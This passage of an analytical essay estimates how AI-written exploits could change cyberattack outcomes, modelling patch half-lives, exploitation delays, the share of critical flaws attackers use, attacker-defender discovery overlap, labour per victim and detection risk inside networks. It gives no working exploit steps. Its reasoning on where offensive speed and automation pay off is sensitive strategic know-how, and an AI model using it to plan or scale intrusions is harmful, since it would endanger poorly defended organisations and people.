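Other data suggest that faster attackers could gain more. The Decoder's *AI finds plenty of security flaws* cites VulnCheck data showing that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed exploitation was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 a year earlier. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems are patched every 87 days, about 38% of the original total are still unpatched after 120 days and 53% after 80. Attacking on the day of disclosure instead of 80 days later would increase the number of systems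 attackers could reach by another 89%. That probably overstates the gain, since attackers may have had an exploit long before anyone confirmed an attack. Extra speed after disclosure also wouldn't help with the 23% of flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of disclosure.

Counting systems also gives a bank and a forgotten test page equal weight. If valuable targets are patched first, the early days matter more than the count suggests. Suppose 5% of systems hold half of the value to an attacker and have a half-life of 2 days, while the rest have a half-life of 87 days. After ten days, 88% of all systems are still open, so an attacker with an instant exploit could reach only 14% more systems than one who took ten days. But the open systems hold only 48% of the value, so the faster attacker could gain more than twice as much.

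Heartbleed followed this pattern, as nearly all of the 100 most popular websites were safe within a day. Equifax was an exception, an extremely valuable target that patched most of its systems promptly but left one open for months. Large organisations have many systems, and an attacker may need only one, so value and quick patching do not always go together. Speed probably matters most for targets with a few well-known servers, and less for those with thousands of systems and a poor inventory.

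### The flaws attackers had no time for

AI could also increase the damage by letting attackers use more flaws. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, reports that CISA added about 240 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while about 4,000 flaws published that year were rated "critical." He attributes most of this 17-fold gap to attackers' lack of time. As AI takes over exploit writing, he expects attackers to use every exploitable flaw.

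The factor of 17 assumes that every critical flaw is useful to an attacker, as Chauvin notes. Many are not, because the affected program may be rare or the attack may need an unusual setting. The autonomous agent that Unit 42 studied found thousands of exposed systems but could not break into any it checked. The two numbers also cover different things, since CISA's list includes older and lower-rated flaws and misses some attacks.

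The Decoder's article has more direct evidence against a rapid change. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the AI-discovered flaws VulnCheck tracked, about the usual rate. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings, which had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. If finding flaws had been attackers' main difficulty, they might have exploited a larger share of these.

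But Chauvin's argument is about turning published flaws into attacks, and few attackers had a model good at this in the first half of 2026. Google's later count of flaws first exploited after a patch fits his argument better, though the growing number of published flaws could also explain it. A clearer test would be whether attackers exploit a growing *share* of critical flaws now that capable open-weight models are available.

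Chauvin expects the supply of flaws to shrink eventually. He guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier methods together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they examined. In the past, attackers and defenders each searched a small part of all software and rarely found the same flaws. If both search nearly everything, defenders will know about most of the flaws attackers find.

The path there may be worse than the starting point. Suppose a set of programs has 1,000 flaws, and attackers and defenders search independently.

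| Share each side finds | Found by attackers | Of those, unknown to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | 187.5 |
| 95% | 950 | 47.5 |

Even when each side finds 75%, attackers have about four times as many secret flaws as when each finds 5%. Murphy and Stone describe a similar result from a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, in which extra investment on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. Chauvin thinks two sides using the same model would find many of the same flaws, which would lower the peak. The table also ignores the delay before a patch is ready and installed.

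### Speed, flaws and victims compared

The number of systems that attackers break into in a year is roughly

flaws used × vulnerable systems per flaw × share still open × share of those that attackers break into.

AI could raise the first, third and fourth of these. The table shows how far each could rise before reaching its limit. The first two limits come from the 86% median and Chauvin's count. For victims, the table gives one case for the PaperCut campaign, with about 1,000 exposed servers, and another for a hypothetical group that has so far broken into 1% of the systems open to it.

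| What AI improves | From | To | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of exploits | 86% still open | 100% | 1.16 times |
| Number of flaws used | 240 | 4,000 | 17 times |
| Victims, PaperCut | 440 | about 1,000 | 2.3 times |
| Victims, group at 1% | 1% | 100% | 100 times |

These figures are upper limits, not forecasts, and the second is probably far too high. Some of the 4,000 flaws are of little use, and many would lead attackers to the same victims. Suppose each flaw leaves a random 0.1% of organisations open to attack. Then 21% of organisations would have at least one of 240 flaws, and 98% would have at least one of 4,000, which is less than five times as many organisations. In practice the increase could be smaller still, because organisations that neglect one patch tend to neglect others.

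The possible gain from pursuing more victims varies widely. The PaperCut campaign used up much of its available pool, but if Murphy and Stone are right that labour is scarce, most groups attack far fewer systems than they could. For example, an operator who works 2,000 hours a year and spends 40 hours on each victim would attack 50 a year. Enlarging the pool of open systems by 16%, from 50,000 to 58,000, would not change that number. If agents cut the work to 4 hours per victim, the same operator could attack 500.

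This suggests that saving labour matters more than saving days, at least for attackers who want many victims and don't mind which. It also means that slow patching has so far done less harm than the survival curves alone would suggest, because attackers never had time to get to most unpatched systems. An attacker targeting one particular organisation gains nothing from more victims elsewhere, but reaching a key server a day before its owner patches it could decide whether the attack works.

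### Detection, filtering and profit

The calculation above counts every break-in equally, as do Cosandal and colleagues. For most attackers, though, the first server is a starting point. The PaperCut operator had gained full control of only 12 networks from 440 compromised servers when researchers last checked.

Heelan (2026) explains in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* why the later steps may be harder to automate. An agent can develop an exploit on its own copy of a program and fail a thousand times without consequences. Inside a victim's network, it has to explore the live system, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the attack. If each action has a 2% chance of exposing the intruder, only 36% of intrusions remain undetected after 50 actions.

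That would seriously hinder an attack on one chosen company. It matters less to a campaign against hundreds, which can fail against most of its targets and still succeed against many. Chauvin sees fast progress in live intrusions and expects them to remain a problem long after new flaws become rare. He worries most about small targets, which often have weak defences and were previously not worth an attacker's time. He thinks AI intrusions could make cybercrime cost vulnerable people at least ten times as much.

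The formulas also leave out filtering rules. A rule that protected half of the open systems would reduce attackers' reach by far more than the 16% that instant exploits add, unless attackers learned to get around it.

More break-ins may not bring in proportionally more money if the new victims are poorer, have less valuable data or can rebuild their systems. Chauvin expects criminals to invent new ways to profit from such victims, which would remove part of this limit. Murray and colleagues include payment in their study, and the human experts in it disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.

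An attack can reach many computers and still earn little money, as WannaCry did. According to Murphy and Stone, it collected only about $250,000 in ransom, or roughly a dollar or less per infected computer, which would be a poor return for a criminal business. But it caused more than $4 billion in losses. Low profits would therefore do little to deter an attacker who wants to cause disruption.
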